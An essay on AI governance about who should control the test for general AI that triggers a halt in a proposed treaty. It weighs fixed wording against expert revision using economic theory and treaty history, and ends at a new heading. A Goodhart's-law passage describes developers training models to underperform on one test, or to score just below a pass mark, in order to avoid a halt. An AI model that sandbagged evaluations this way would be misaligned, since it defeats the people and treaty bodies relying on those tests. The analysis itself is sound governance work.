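# Fixed Treaty Wording or Expert Revision: Who Should Control the Test for General AI in a Halt Agreement

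## What a generality trigger is and which parts of it can be revised

A generality trigger is a condition in a treaty that starts a halt to specified AI training or development when a system shows broad ability at or above the human level. Breadth here means how much of the range of human mental abilities a single system has. Researchers usually call a system with that breadth artificial general intelligence (AGI), and keep the term artificial superintelligence for one far beyond human ability. Negotiators could instead base a trigger on one dangerous skill, such as helping a user make a pathogen, or on the amount of computation used to train a system. So far, generality triggers exist only in proposals.

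The wording matters because once a system meets the test, companies have to stop work on which they have spent vast sums, and the government whose companies are ahead loses its chance to extend that lead. The term AGI has already "steered trillions of dollars in investment", as the journalist George Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026). Every party therefore has a reason to argue about the test. A state whose laboratory is about to meet it gains from a test that is harder to meet, while a state well behind gains from an easier one, since a halt would stop the leader and have little effect on the follower. A leader that already has the system it wants may also come to favour an easy test, because a halt would hold its rivals where they are.

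These parties could argue in good faith, because there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. The AGI Society, a research association, pointed this out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), after executives of NVIDIA and OpenAI declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, without giving a definition or a threshold.

### Three layers in one clause

An invented clause shows the parts of a trigger:

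> The Parties shall halt covered training when the Technical Body finds that an AI system matches skilled adults across most cognitive tasks. A system does so when it scores at least 90% on every test in Annex A.

The phrase "matches skilled adults across most cognitive tasks" states the treaty's concept. The tests in Annex A, with their 90% pass mark, form the operational test used to decide whether a system fits that concept. The Technical Body's decision about a particular system is the finding.

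Suppose the parties replace "most cognitive tasks" with "most paid work" and leave the annex alone. The concept has changed, but the same systems still pass. At the next review of the annex, however, a set of puzzles may be a fair sample of cognitive tasks but a poor sample of paid work, so the reviewers would now have grounds to remove it.

Now suppose the parties keep the concept and its sentence about skilled adults but raise the pass mark from 90% to 95%. A system that scores 92% would no longer trigger a halt. Replacing a test in the annex could have the same effect, as could a new rule on how much time or memory a system may use.

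The finding can change even when the concept and the test stay the same. The Technical Body might rule that a system has passed, then withdraw the ruling after learning that the developer had trained the system on the test questions. It might also postpone making a ruling.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make similar distinctions for AI evaluation in general. Their framework, taken from the social sciences, has four levels: a broad background concept, an explicit definition that narrows it, the instruments that measure it (such as scoring rules) and the resulting measurements. They separate debates about whether the definition captures what people want it to (conceptual) from debates about whether the instruments measure what the definition describes (operational). One benefit they see is that people outside machine learning can then take part in the conceptual debates.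 In a treaty, this would suggest that governments should debate the concept and experts should debate the annex.

The concept and its tests are not fully separate. Wallach and colleagues warn that without an explicit definition, choices about meaning end up inside the measurement instruments, where outsiders can hardly get at them. The phrase "most cognitive tasks" is not very explicit, so a body with power over Annex A alone could change what counts as general without amending the concept, for instance by dropping every test of learning from experience.

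ARC Prize, an organisation that builds tests of machine intelligence, provides a real example of all these layers. Its concept of AGI is the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. One of its operational tests is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. About 500 members of the public played them first, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's model needed fewer actions than that baseline on 96% of levels and scored 99.9%. It still declined to call Astra AGI, arguing that the games have fixed rules and set goals and the real world does not. A treaty body could likewise accept a near-perfect measurement and make no finding of general AI, unless its treaty tied the finding to the score.

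The 99.9% also depended on the set-up. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, Astra scored at most 62.7%. It scored 99.9% in a set-up that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Under the invented clause, with its 90% pass mark, the same model playing the same games would trigger a halt in the second set-up but not in the first. Even within the standard set-up, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed. OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, which it reported in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

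Both set-ups are legitimate. ARC Prize defends the standard one because it treats every company's model alike, and because ARC Prize believes a future AGI should manage under those conditions. The other set-up measures how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. Two governments could each sincerely prefer a different set-up, and a treaty that named the benchmark but left out the set-up would not resolve their disagreement.

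### Two options, and five ways a treaty changes

Under fixed wording, the parties write the test into the treaty, and only a formal amendment can change it. Under delegated revision, the treaty lets a body or an official change the test without a new treaty. Even under fixed wording, someone has to decide whether particular systems meet the test.

A treaty can also combine fixed wording with definitions that are easier to revise. In a draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Article II defines superintelligence in words. Under Article XIV, amendments to the main text need every party's acceptance, but a secretariat can change "specific definitions" if a majority of an executive council agrees.

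Between a text that nobody can touch and a body that can rewrite it at will, international law offers several ordinary methods of change.

**Amendment** is the formal way to change the test. The default rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which governs how treaties work. Every party has the right to take part in negotiating an amendment, but the amendment binds only the parties that join it. Suppose ten states have a halt treaty and seven of them accept a new test. The new test applies among those seven, but the old one still applies between any of them and any of the other three. This is awkward for a halt, since few states would stop because of a test that their rival has not accepted. However, a treaty can replace the default rules with its own, and many do.

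The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that restricts chemicals which destroy the ozone layer, lets its parties change existing limits through **adjustment**. Under Article 2 of the original text, as published by the United Nations Environment Programme, the parties start from expert assessments and try to reach consensus. If that fails, they can decide by a two-thirds vote, provided the majority also accounts for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. The decision binds all parties without ratification, including those that voted against it, normally six months after formal notice.

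**Tacit acceptance** means that a change takes effect on a set date unless enough states object before then. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the method after its 1960 treaty on safety at sea proved hard to amend, as it describes in *Conventions*. Amendments to that treaty needed explicit acceptance, usually by two thirds of the parties, and none of those adopted between 1966 and 1973 received enough. Under the 1974 replacement, most technical changes take effect after two years unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. The IMO says that amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

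An **opt-out** is a state's right to exempt itself from a particular change by objecting to it. It often accompanies tacit acceptance, under which enough objections stop the change for everybody, but an opt-out frees only the state that objects. For example, the United Nations Treaty Series records that a change to the whaling rules of 1971 came into force the following January for every member government except Japan and the Soviet Union, which had objected. In a halt treaty, the state most likely to opt out would be the one whose system the new test would catch.

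**Reinterpretation** changes how the parties read the text without changing the text itself. Under the Vienna Convention, interpreters must take into account the parties' later agreements about a treaty's meaning, and later practice that shows such agreement. If every party spent five years treating "cognitive tasks" as excluding anything that needs a body, that practice would count, even if the treaty gave no one the power to revise it. Interpretation also starts from the ordinary meaning of words. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of the field's vocabulary, warns that courts may therefore read a term such as "advanced AI" differently from the experts who coined it. This makes "AGI" a risky term to fix in a treaty. Musser noted that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others present systems still lack essential faculties. The Convention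 lets parties give a term a special meaning, so drafters who want a stable concept can write their own definition.

### Goalpost-moving in both directions

Goalpost-moving means changing a test because of who has passed it or is about to pass it, rather than because the test measures badly. People mostly use the phrase for making a test harder each time a system reaches the required level, so that a halt never comes. The term should also cover making a test easier, since a majority of states could ease it until a rival's system passes and so trigger a halt without cause.

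In public debate, people have argued for both looser and stricter definitions of AGI. For decades, researchers responded to each advance, from chess programs to chatbots, by redrawing the line between human and machine to keep the two apart. According to Musser, the leading companies are now trying to erase that line. The consultancy Forrester, by contrast, complained in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that independent critics were pushing the definition towards superintelligence.

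The definition depends on the reason for a change, which the text of the change does not reveal. In the earlier example, if the Technical Body moves the mark from 90% to 95% a week after the leading laboratory scores 92%, it looks like an attempt to keep that laboratory from meeting the trigger. If the body also has evidence that half the questions had leaked into training data, the same change could be a repair to the test. Leaving a test alone can also serve a party's interest, since a state that benefits from a worn-out test can simply block its replacement. A rule against all revision would therefore prevent goalpost-moving through the text, but it would not correct a test that had come to favour one side by accident.

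### The case for each option

One argument for fixed wording is that states agree to it before they know which of them will build the first system to pass the test. Each therefore has some reason to want a test it could accept whether or not it is the one that has to stop. Once they know, a vote on the test becomes a vote on who must stop. Fixed wording holds them to what they accepted earlier. Another argument is consent. In comments to the United Nations on treaty-making, Mexico said that changes that skip ratification should be the exception, and only for technical annexes. Mali, in the same exercise, wanted simplified amendment for certain categories of treaty. An annex of AI tests is technical, but Mexico's exception hardly seems to cover one whose pass mark decides whether an industry stops.

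The case for revisable criteria starts from how quickly tests become outdated. ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored 0.43% on it and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. By September, Astra had scored 99.9%. The designers had expected that counting the actions a player needs would keep distinguishing people from machines, but it did so for only about six months. If negotiators had fixed a 90% score on that benchmark as their trigger in the spring, they could have faced a halt in the autumn because of a test that its own makers do not accept as proof of AGI.

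Older technology rules have the same weakness. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* uses the term "governance misspecification" for a legal definition that stands in for the real aim and then stops matching it. In the 1990s the United States set a threshold for exports of "high-performance computers" at 195 million theoretical operations per second, and had to update it six times within a decade as ordinary machines overtook it. The Outer Space Treaty bans placing nuclear weapons "in orbit", and the Soviet Union developed a weapon that would travel through space without completing an orbit.

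Some forms of revision are also slow. Tacit acceptance at the IMO takes three to four times as long as ARC-AGI-3 lasted. A Montreal Protocol adjustment takes about a year, because proposals must circulate six months before the meeting and the decision normally takes effect six months after notice. If AI tests keep failing at the present rate, only a standing body with real discretion could replace them in time, and a suspicious state would find that arrangement the hardest to accept. The choice between the options depends largely on whether one expects tests to go wrong by themselves more often than parties tamper with good ones.

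Evidence on that question comes from several places. Economists and political scientists have theories about when to limit a decision-maker's discretion. The law of treaties determines what fixed wording can keep from changing. Parties to treaties on ozone, whales, chemicals and drugs have revised the treaties' lists and limits for decades, and the World Health Organization has a comparable record of declaring emergencies on expert advice. AI laws, company contracts and benchmarks already contain tests that someone can change, and there are a few complete drafts of halt treaties. No generality trigger has yet operated in a treaty, so all the treaty evidence is by analogy. The analogy is closest on motive, since whaling states and chemical producers also had money at stake when the rules came up for revision. It is weakest on measurement, because parties to the Montreal Protocol can count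 tonnes of a known chemical, while generality has no agreed unit.

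## What theory predicts about fixed rules and delegated judgment

Legislatures face the same choice in ordinary law and central banking, where they can write a fixed rule or leave the decision to someone's judgment. Economists and legal scholars have studied this choice for decades. Some of their arguments favor fixing the generality trigger in the treaty and others favor delegating it, because they address different kinds of failure.

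### Settling the test before or after a system exists

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compared laws written as rules with laws written as standards. With a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, lawmakers decide in advance what is allowed. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, a court decides after somebody has driven whether the speed was excessive. A rule usually takes more work to write, since lawmakers have to investigate before any case arises. A standard takes more work to use, since drivers have to guess what a court will think and the court has to decide each case.

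The better choice therefore depends on how often the law will apply. If a rule costs an extra W to write and saves c each time someone uses it, it becomes the cheaper option after W/c uses. Suppose fixing a test in advance costs an extra $50 million in research and negotiation, and judging each system without one costs an extra $2 million. The rule then pays for itself after 25 systems. Every system that might meet a halt trigger counts towards that total, because somebody has to assess it even if it falls short. A fixed test could therefore be cheaper even though the trigger may fire only once, for a system unlike any before it. If the treaty covers every frontier model, 25 assessments could come quite soon.

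Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to comply with a rule they can easily look up in advance than with a standard whose content is decided after they act. A company planning a training run that will take months would benefit from knowing the rule before it starts.

Kaplow separated this question of timing from the question of detail, since a rule can be one line or hundreds of pages. A delegated revision can be either a rule or a standard, depending on when it is made. A body that publishes a new annex before developers start training their next models is writing a rule, even if it does so years after the treaty. If it changes the annex after a model has been scored, it is deciding that one case, much as a court applying a standard would.

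### A promise that becomes tempting to break

Saving effort on drafting does little good if the parties abandon the test once it detects general AI. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explained why even honest policymakers who agree on an aim might do that. Economists call the problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan at the time people make it is no longer the best when they have to carry it out. The idea helped win Kydland and Prescott the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics.

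One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built houses there, and nobody would if people were sure it would never build dams and levees. But once the houses exist, the best choice is to protect them. Builders can predict this, so they build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the dams and levees.

In the two-period version, people make private decisions x₁ in the first period, and the policy π₂ follows in the second. An official who chooses π₂ in the second period treats x₁ as settled and picks whatever gives the best result from then on. But people chose x₁ partly by predicting π₂, and the best plan takes account of that effect, ∂x₁/∂π₂, which the official ignores. The official's choice matches the best plan only if the expected policy does not influence earlier decisions, or if those decisions do not affect the result.

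They applied their argument mainly to inflation. They assumed that unemployment, u, equals u* + λ(xᵉ − x), where u* is its natural rate, x is inflation, xᵉ is the inflation people expect and λ is a positive constant. A government can push unemployment below u* by creating more inflation than people expect. But people come to expect it, so unemployment goes back to u* and the higher inflation remains.

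In a halt treaty, the data centres and half-trained models take the place of the houses. If companies expect the parties to relax the test when it starts to bind, they will keep investing until they reach the limit it sets. Halting would then destroy far more value than anyone had planned for, and relaxing the test may be the best decision available at that point. If the companies had expected the parties to keep the test unchanged, they might have invested some of the money elsewhere.

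Kydland and Prescott thought policymakers could go wrong without being "stupid or evil", so better people would not solve this problem. They preferred simple rules because everyone can see when a policymaker breaks them. They also suggested a two-year delay before changes take effect, perhaps with an exception for emergencies. This delay would stop a government from changing the test at the last minute to rescue its leading laboratory. But two years is four times as long as scores on ARC-AGI-3 took to rise from near zero to near perfect.

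Their argument leaves room for revision because it allows policies that depend on events. A commitment could be to "replace any test whose questions have leaked". Somebody still has to judge whether the questions leaked, and the testers will know more about that than the governments do. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) studies a central bank that similarly has information others lack. In the paper's model, the best arrangement is to cap inflation and let the bank choose freely below the cap. The bank should have less freedom as the temptation to inflate grows relative to the value of its information. A treaty could likewise limit how far the body may move a pass mark, as one-way rules do.

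The analogy with monetary policy is weak in one respect, because Kydland and Prescott assumed a single objective for the whole society and the parties to a halt treaty do not share one. A state whose companies are well behind is not tempted to relax the test when the leader is about to meet it. Time inconsistency is mainly a problem with the leader and its allies, so how serious it is depends on how many votes they have.

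### Choosing a more cautious judge

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, suggested that a society can gain by keeping discretion but giving it to a central banker who cares more about inflation than the society does. The public knows that such a banker has little interest in surprise inflation, so people expect less inflation. The drawback is that the banker does too little to steady employment when there are large shocks to supply, such as a jump in the price of oil. Rogoff showed that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

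For a halt treaty, this would mean appointing experts who worry more than the governments do about missing a generally intelligent system. They would be less willing to reinterpret a definition to avoid a halt that was due. They would also be slower to accept that a system had passed for a bad reason, such as leaked questions, so they would order more needless halts. Members who gave no weight to the harm a halt would do would order one immediately, and few states would sign a treaty that gave them that power. A cautious body would resist changes that made the test harder to pass, but if the states that are behind wanted an easier test in order to stop the leader, it is likely to side with them.

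The expert body might also not stay independent. Rogoff later recalled that referees had called an independent central bank a superficial veil, which a government could remove whenever it liked. He thought that setting up a separate institution creates enough friction to matter, and most economists came to agree. Dziuda and Pflueger (2025) describe central bank independence as widely successful but apparently under threat in recent years. No single government could abolish a treaty body by passing a law, but a powerful one could leave the treaty or refuse the testers access to its models. The friction would therefore depend mostly on the consequences that government would face for doing so.

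### Developers respond to the test

The people whose models take the test can also undermine it, and Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, concerns this danger. Under its original form, which Steele (1999) quotes in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Steele stresses that the regularity may be genuine, but it holds under the institutions that existed when people collected the data, and using it for control changes those institutions. Scores on a set of puzzles may track general ability well among models whose makers had no special reason to care about the puzzles, but a treaty that ties a halt to the score gives makers a reason to care.

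Developers want high scores on ordinary benchmarks, so the usual worry is that scores overstate ability. A halt trigger gives any company that wants to keep developing AI a reason to score low. The invented clause in the previous section requires at least 90% on every test in Annex A, so such a company would need to keep its model weak on only one of them. It could train the model to do badly on that test, or neglect a skill that few customers pay for. A company that would welcome a halt, perhaps because its rivals are catching up, has the opposite incentive and may train its model to pass the tests.

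*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several reasons a measure can fail once it becomes a target. In adversarial failure, someone with other aims exploits the measure. In extremal failure, a relationship that held in ordinary cases breaks down in extreme ones, even if nobody cheats. Secret or rotating questions help against adversarial failure, but they do little if puzzle scores stop tracking general ability in systems much stronger than those the designers studied. In that case, the expert body needs the power to adopt a different kind of test.

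Goodhart's law therefore favours revision, but each new test also becomes a target. Kydland and Prescott simulated a similar cycle with tax credits for investment. In their simulations, the government estimated how firms invest and set the best policy on the assumption that firms would keep behaving that way. When the firms changed their behaviour, it estimated again. In one run the economy did better for two rounds, then worse, and ended up worse off than with no active policy. In another, the swings grew with every round. The simulations used plausible but unverified numbers, so they show only that the cycle can go wrong. A treaty body that revised its annex after every major release might fall into the same cycle, unless it worked out how developers would respond to a new test before adopting it.

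### What states have done about uncertainty

When governments cannot foresee an agreement's effects, they often give it an end date and expect to negotiate again, rather than fix the terms for good or hand them to a body. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2005) formally derived that states should use end dates more when uncertainty is high and when they are averse to risk, and less when using them is burdensome.

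In an earlier model, from Koremenos (2001), *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, renegotiation is valuable because states learn how an agreement is working, but they learn less when other causes also affect the results. If AI progress slowed under a treaty, for example, the parties might not know whether the treaty or a chip shortage was responsible. Her case study was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose parties first agreed to a 25-year term and extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995.

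To test the theory, Koremenos drew 234 agreements at random from the United Nations Treaty Series (*Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, 2019). They date from 1925 to 2004 and cover economics, the environment, human rights and security. One group of coders judged what problem the states had faced, and a separate group recorded the provisions, so that nobody could infer the problem from the solution. At least two coders read each agreement, and they disagreed on about 4% of the quantitative questions (Koremenos, working paper, 2009). Uncertainty counted as high if shocks could substantially change who gained, or if it was very unclear how the agreement would work in practice. About 60% of the sample met that description, and the data strongly supported the predicted link between high uncertainty and end dates. Her book *The Continent of International Law* reports that more than 80% of the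 economic agreements had an end date, compared with just over half of the environmental ones.

The dispute over a generality trigger quite closely resembles the one over export quotas in the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which were meant to support the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers with growing harvests wanted room to expand. Both sides could sign because the agreement had a limited term. After later renegotiations, Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2% to 30.8% by 1983. An annex of AI tests with an expiry date might attract signatures in the same way. However, the coffee quotas lasted six years before their first revision. An exporter that lost part of its share could also still sell coffee, whereas a state that loses the argument over a generality trigger has to stop the AI work in dispute.

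Permanent terms also seem to slow negotiations. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as agreements with an end date and other short-term agreements. States presumably bargain harder over terms they expect to be bound by indefinitely.

Koremenos found that almost half of agreements delegate some function to another body, and that states delegate more often when they face uncertainty or have reasons to cheat. A halt treaty would involve both. But the function states most commonly delegate is settling disputes, a smaller power than rewriting the test. She also expected less complete agreements to rely more on arbitrators and courts. When she measured completeness by adding up features such as length and precision, the correlation was almost zero (−0.027). When she used a statistical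 technique that extracts what those features have in common, it was −0.451. Because the result depends so heavily on the measure, it only weakly supports the idea that states use arbitrators and courts to fill gaps in vague treaties.

Her sample records what governments chose, which is some evidence that they found end dates useful, but it does not establish that end dates made the agreements work better. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that the legal institutions already surrounding an agreement also affect its duration.

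### A break-even calculation

A small calculation, with invented numbers, makes it easier to compare the risk of a stale test with the risk of a captured body. Suppose that a fixed test has a 10% chance each year of ceasing to measure what it should, and that nobody repairs it. The chance that it is still sound after t years is 0.9ᵗ, which is about 59% after five years. A revising body always keeps its test sound, but there is a probability q that an interested party captures it and it blocks a halt that is due. Let an error from a stale test cost 1 and an error from capture cost k. The expected cost is then 1 − 0.9ᵗ under fixed wording and q × k under delegation, so delegation is better when

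q × k < 1 − 0.9ᵗ.

The table gives the highest probability of capture at which delegation still breaks even.

| Age of the fixed test | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 2 years | 19% | 10% | 4% |
| 5 years | 41% | 20% | 8% |
| 10 years | 65% | 33% | 13% |

If the two errors are equally bad, a treaty that may wait five years for its trigger should delegate unless the chance of capture is above 41%. If a blocked halt is five times as bad as the other error, a 9% chance is too high. The rate at which tests go stale matters just as much. At 50% a year, which may be closer to recent experience with AI benchmarks, the break-even chance of capture for equally bad errors is 50% after one year.

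The calculation gives all stale-test errors the same weight, although a stale test can start a halt too early as well as miss one. If half of these errors are needless halts, each a quarter as harmful as a missed halt, the average stale-test error does five eighths as much harm as a blocked halt. This makes k 1.6 and lowers the five-year break-even from 41% to 26%. Governments that think a needless halt would be a disaster would get a higher break-even.

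The chance of capture is also unlikely to stay constant. Hardly anyone may care about the annex for years, until a leading laboratory comes within a few points of the pass mark. If the chance of capture is 5% in quiet years but 50% in the year a halt falls due, the comparison should use 50%, and with k = 1 fixed wording is then the better choice at five years. The expert body might still be the better choice for repairs made well before any system is close to passing.

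Fixed wording is also open to capture, because someone still has to make the finding. If an interested party has a 10% chance of blocking a finding under a fixed test that is still sound, the five-year break-even for k = 1 rises to about 47%. A real revising body would sometimes replace a good test with a bad one, or act too late, which lowers the figure again.

Theory can establish the direction of each of these effects but not the probabilities, and reasonable values of q and k can reverse the answer. Kydland and Prescott's reasoning gives grounds to expect a high q near a halt, but not to estimate how high, and Goodhart's law does not predict how quickly a test will decay. Estimates have to come from experience, starting with how long the wording of existing treaties has kept the meaning its drafters intended.

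## How treaty words that were never revised have fared

A treaty that is never revised still has to be interpreted. International law has rules for this, and disputes over warships, nuclear tests and missile defence show what governments have done with unchanged words and numbers.

### The rules for reading a treaty

The main rules for interpreting treaties are in Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention, reproduced in Villiger's *Commentary on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (2009). Article 31 covers ordinary meaning, special meanings, and the parties' later agreements and practice, as already described. It also requires interpreters to read a treaty in good faith, in context and in the light of its object and purpose. The context includes the preamble and annexes. Article 32 lets interpreters consult the negotiating records to confirm a meaning, or to find one when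 Article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or produces an absurd result. The law firm Aceris Law explains that Article 31 takes precedence, which protects the treaty's plain language.

Neither article specifies whether the ordinary meaning is the one at signing or the one today. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court for disputes between states, had to decide this in a case about the San Juan River. An 1858 treaty gave Nicaragua the river and gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate part of it "con objetos de comercio". In the 1990s Nicaragua began charging fees for passengers on Costa Rican boats, and in 2005 Costa Rica sued. Nicaragua argued that in 1858 "commerce" meant trade in goods. Costa Rica argued that it covered almost any dealings between people, including visits by officials who provided health care.

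The court rejected both readings in *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009). When parties use a generic term that they know is likely to change in meaning, and the treaty has a very long or unlimited duration, the court presumes that they intended the meaning to evolve. It therefore applied the present meaning of "commerce", which included carrying paying tourists. The court regarded this as respecting what the parties had intended in 1858, and acknowledged that it had kept to the original meaning in other cases. Lawyers had associated evolving interpretation mainly with regimes such as the European Convention on Human Rights, according to *Case Concerning the Dispute Regarding Navigational and Related Rights* (2011), so the ruling mattered for treaties in general.

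The court rejected Nicaragua's argument that its obligations should be read narrowly because they limited its sovereignty. A state facing a halt might make the same argument. The court also applied the Vienna Convention's rules on interpretation as customary law, although Nicaragua had never joined the Convention. The United States has not joined it either.

The 1858 treaty contained a concept but no test for applying it, so the court had to supply one. It held that a passenger trip is commercial if the carrier receives more than a token price for it. If a halt treaty said only "matches skilled adults across most cognitive tasks", whoever interpreted it would also have to supply a test, with much less guidance.

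### "Human-level across most cognitive tasks"

"Cognitive tasks" is a generic term like "commerce", and a halt treaty might well have no end date, so the court's presumption would probably apply. That could decide whether a halt is due. Suppose people perform 200 kinds of cognitive task when the treaty is signed. Ten years later they have handed 120 of these to machines, still do the other 80, and have taken up 40 new ones. A system matches skilled adults on the 120 tasks that machines took over and on nothing else. Under the original meaning, the system manages 60% of the tasks and a halt is due. If the phrase now means the tasks people currently do, the system manages none of them. If it covers all 240, the system manages half, which is short of "most".

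The term "human-level" has the same problem. By then, skilled adults may do nearly all their work with AI assistants. If the test compares a new system with people as they normally work, the system might have to outperform people who are using it.

Drafters could avoid some of this by specifying adults working without AI, on tasks that people did at the date of signature. The test would then stay the same, but it would gradually stop reflecting the work people do. An expiry date would also help, since the court tied its presumption to treaties of long or continuing duration. The case for keeping the original meaning would be stronger for a five-year treaty.

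Each government would be the first to interpret the phrase, for the companies on its own territory. A technical body could interpret it if the treaty gave it that power. The ICJ can hear a case only if the states involved have consented, and of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only the United Kingdom accepts its jurisdiction in general. States can also withdraw consent. In 2001, during the river dispute, Nicaragua declared that it would no longer accept the court's jurisdiction over treaties from before the end of 1901, though it later agreed to suspend the change for three years and raised no objection when Costa Rica sued. Even without an objection, the judgment came almost four years after the claim. A disputed AI system would probably be several generations out of date after that long.

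### Numbers: how to weigh a ship or a bomb

Countries can dispute compliance even when a treaty sets a numerical limit, which seems to leave less to interpret. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons. It did not enter into force until 1990, but from 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union both said they would respect the limit. The limit never changed, yet the two countries argued for years about whether Soviet tests exceeded it.

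American analysts estimated the size of Soviet explosions from the seismic waves. The rock under the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, carries these waves better than the rock under the Nevada site where the Americans had calibrated their methods, so an explosion of the same size looked larger. The analysts had to subtract a correction from the seismic magnitude. A tenfold increase in yield adds roughly 0.8 to the magnitude, so an error of just 0.1 in the correction changes the estimated yield by a factor of 10^(0.1/0.8), or about 1.33. If the correction was too small by that amount, a test at the legal limit of 150 kilotons would look like one of 200.

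In 1984 the Reagan administration reported that several Soviet tests were likely violations. Many seismologists thought the correction was too small, and in 1986 the Central Intelligence Agency changed its method, which lowered its estimates. Two years later, the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. The original treaty had called for the two sides to exchange geological data and the yields of past tests, which would have improved the correction, but only after both had ratified it. The governments dealt with the problem in 1988 by measuring explosions at each other's sites, and a new protocol in 1990 allowed such measurements for larger tests.

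The negotiators had foreseen some of the difficulty. They agreed in an understanding accompanying the treaty that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. A generality trigger would need a similar margin for error, but its size would be harder to set. The two governments at least agreed on what a kiloton was, whereas a model's score can depend heavily on the set-up, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. A limit on training computation, the usual substitute for a test of generality, would be closer to the kiloton as a measure both sides could agree on.

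The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 went further and defined the measurement in its text. A ship's tonnage was its weight when fully manned and equipped for sea, but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of battleships and similar large warships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, and it capped each new ship of this kind at 35,000 tons. The battleship limits led navies to scrap ships and cancel others, and the totals broadly held until the treaty ended.

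Most of the trouble arose around the treaty's limits and definitions. The treaty capped cruisers at 10,000 tons each but did not limit how many a navy could have, so navies competed in building them. Some Japanese and Italian cruisers were well over the cap, and there were no inspectors to check the tonnage each government reported. The treaty counted a ship as an aircraft carrier only if it exceeded 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the *Ryūjō* at about 8,000 tons to avoid the carrier quota. A later treaty closed this gap in 1930, before Japan had finished the ship. The United States built two carriers that exceeded their special limit of 33,000 tons. Its navy relied on a clause that allowed up to 3,000 extra tons for protection when a country modernised an existing battleship.

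An AI company could train a model to score just below the pass mark, and the *Ryūjō* is probably the closest precedent for that. Japan eventually wanted more than the gaps in the treaty allowed, and in December 1934 it gave the two years' notice that ended the treaty.

### Words: the "broad interpretation" of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles. Under Article V, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to develop, test or deploy such defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. In 1983 President Reagan began a research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, that included space-based lasers. The treaty appeared to rule out testing them.

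In October 1985 the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced on television that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States to develop and test space-based missile defences that used new technology. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, made the legal argument. Article II described a missile defence system as one "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, which Sofaer took to mean that Article V's ban on space-based systems covered only the technology of 1972. A separate agreed statement required the two governments to discuss limits on future systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers. Sofaer argued that this statement would have had little purpose if Article V already banned such systems in space. He also found support in the secret negotiating record.

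The opposing view was that "currently" introduced examples, so Article II defined a system by what it did and Article V covered lasers too. The agreed statement still had a purpose on this view, since it dealt with new technology at the fixed land-based sites where the treaty allowed some defences. Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, rejected Sofaer's new reading, and so did the Soviet government. Both sides used ordinary methods of interpretation. Sofaer relied on the text and the preparatory work, while his critics could also cite 13 years of practice, including what officials had told the Senate in 1972.

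Neither government took the question to a court. Within days, Secretary of State George Shultz said that the broad reading was justified but that the programme would stay within the narrow one. Senator Sam Nunn reviewed the records in 1987 and concluded that the broad reading was wrong, and Congress then limited spending to tests that fitted the narrow one. The next year, when the Senate approved a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, it added a condition that future presidents must keep to the interpretation the Senate had shared at the time of approval. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1993. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave that treaty, and the withdrawal took effect six months later.

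The dispute was over a word that tied a general definition to the technology of its day. If a halt treaty described general AI as "currently consisting of" large language models, the first company with a different design could make the same argument.

### No agreed words: autonomous weapons

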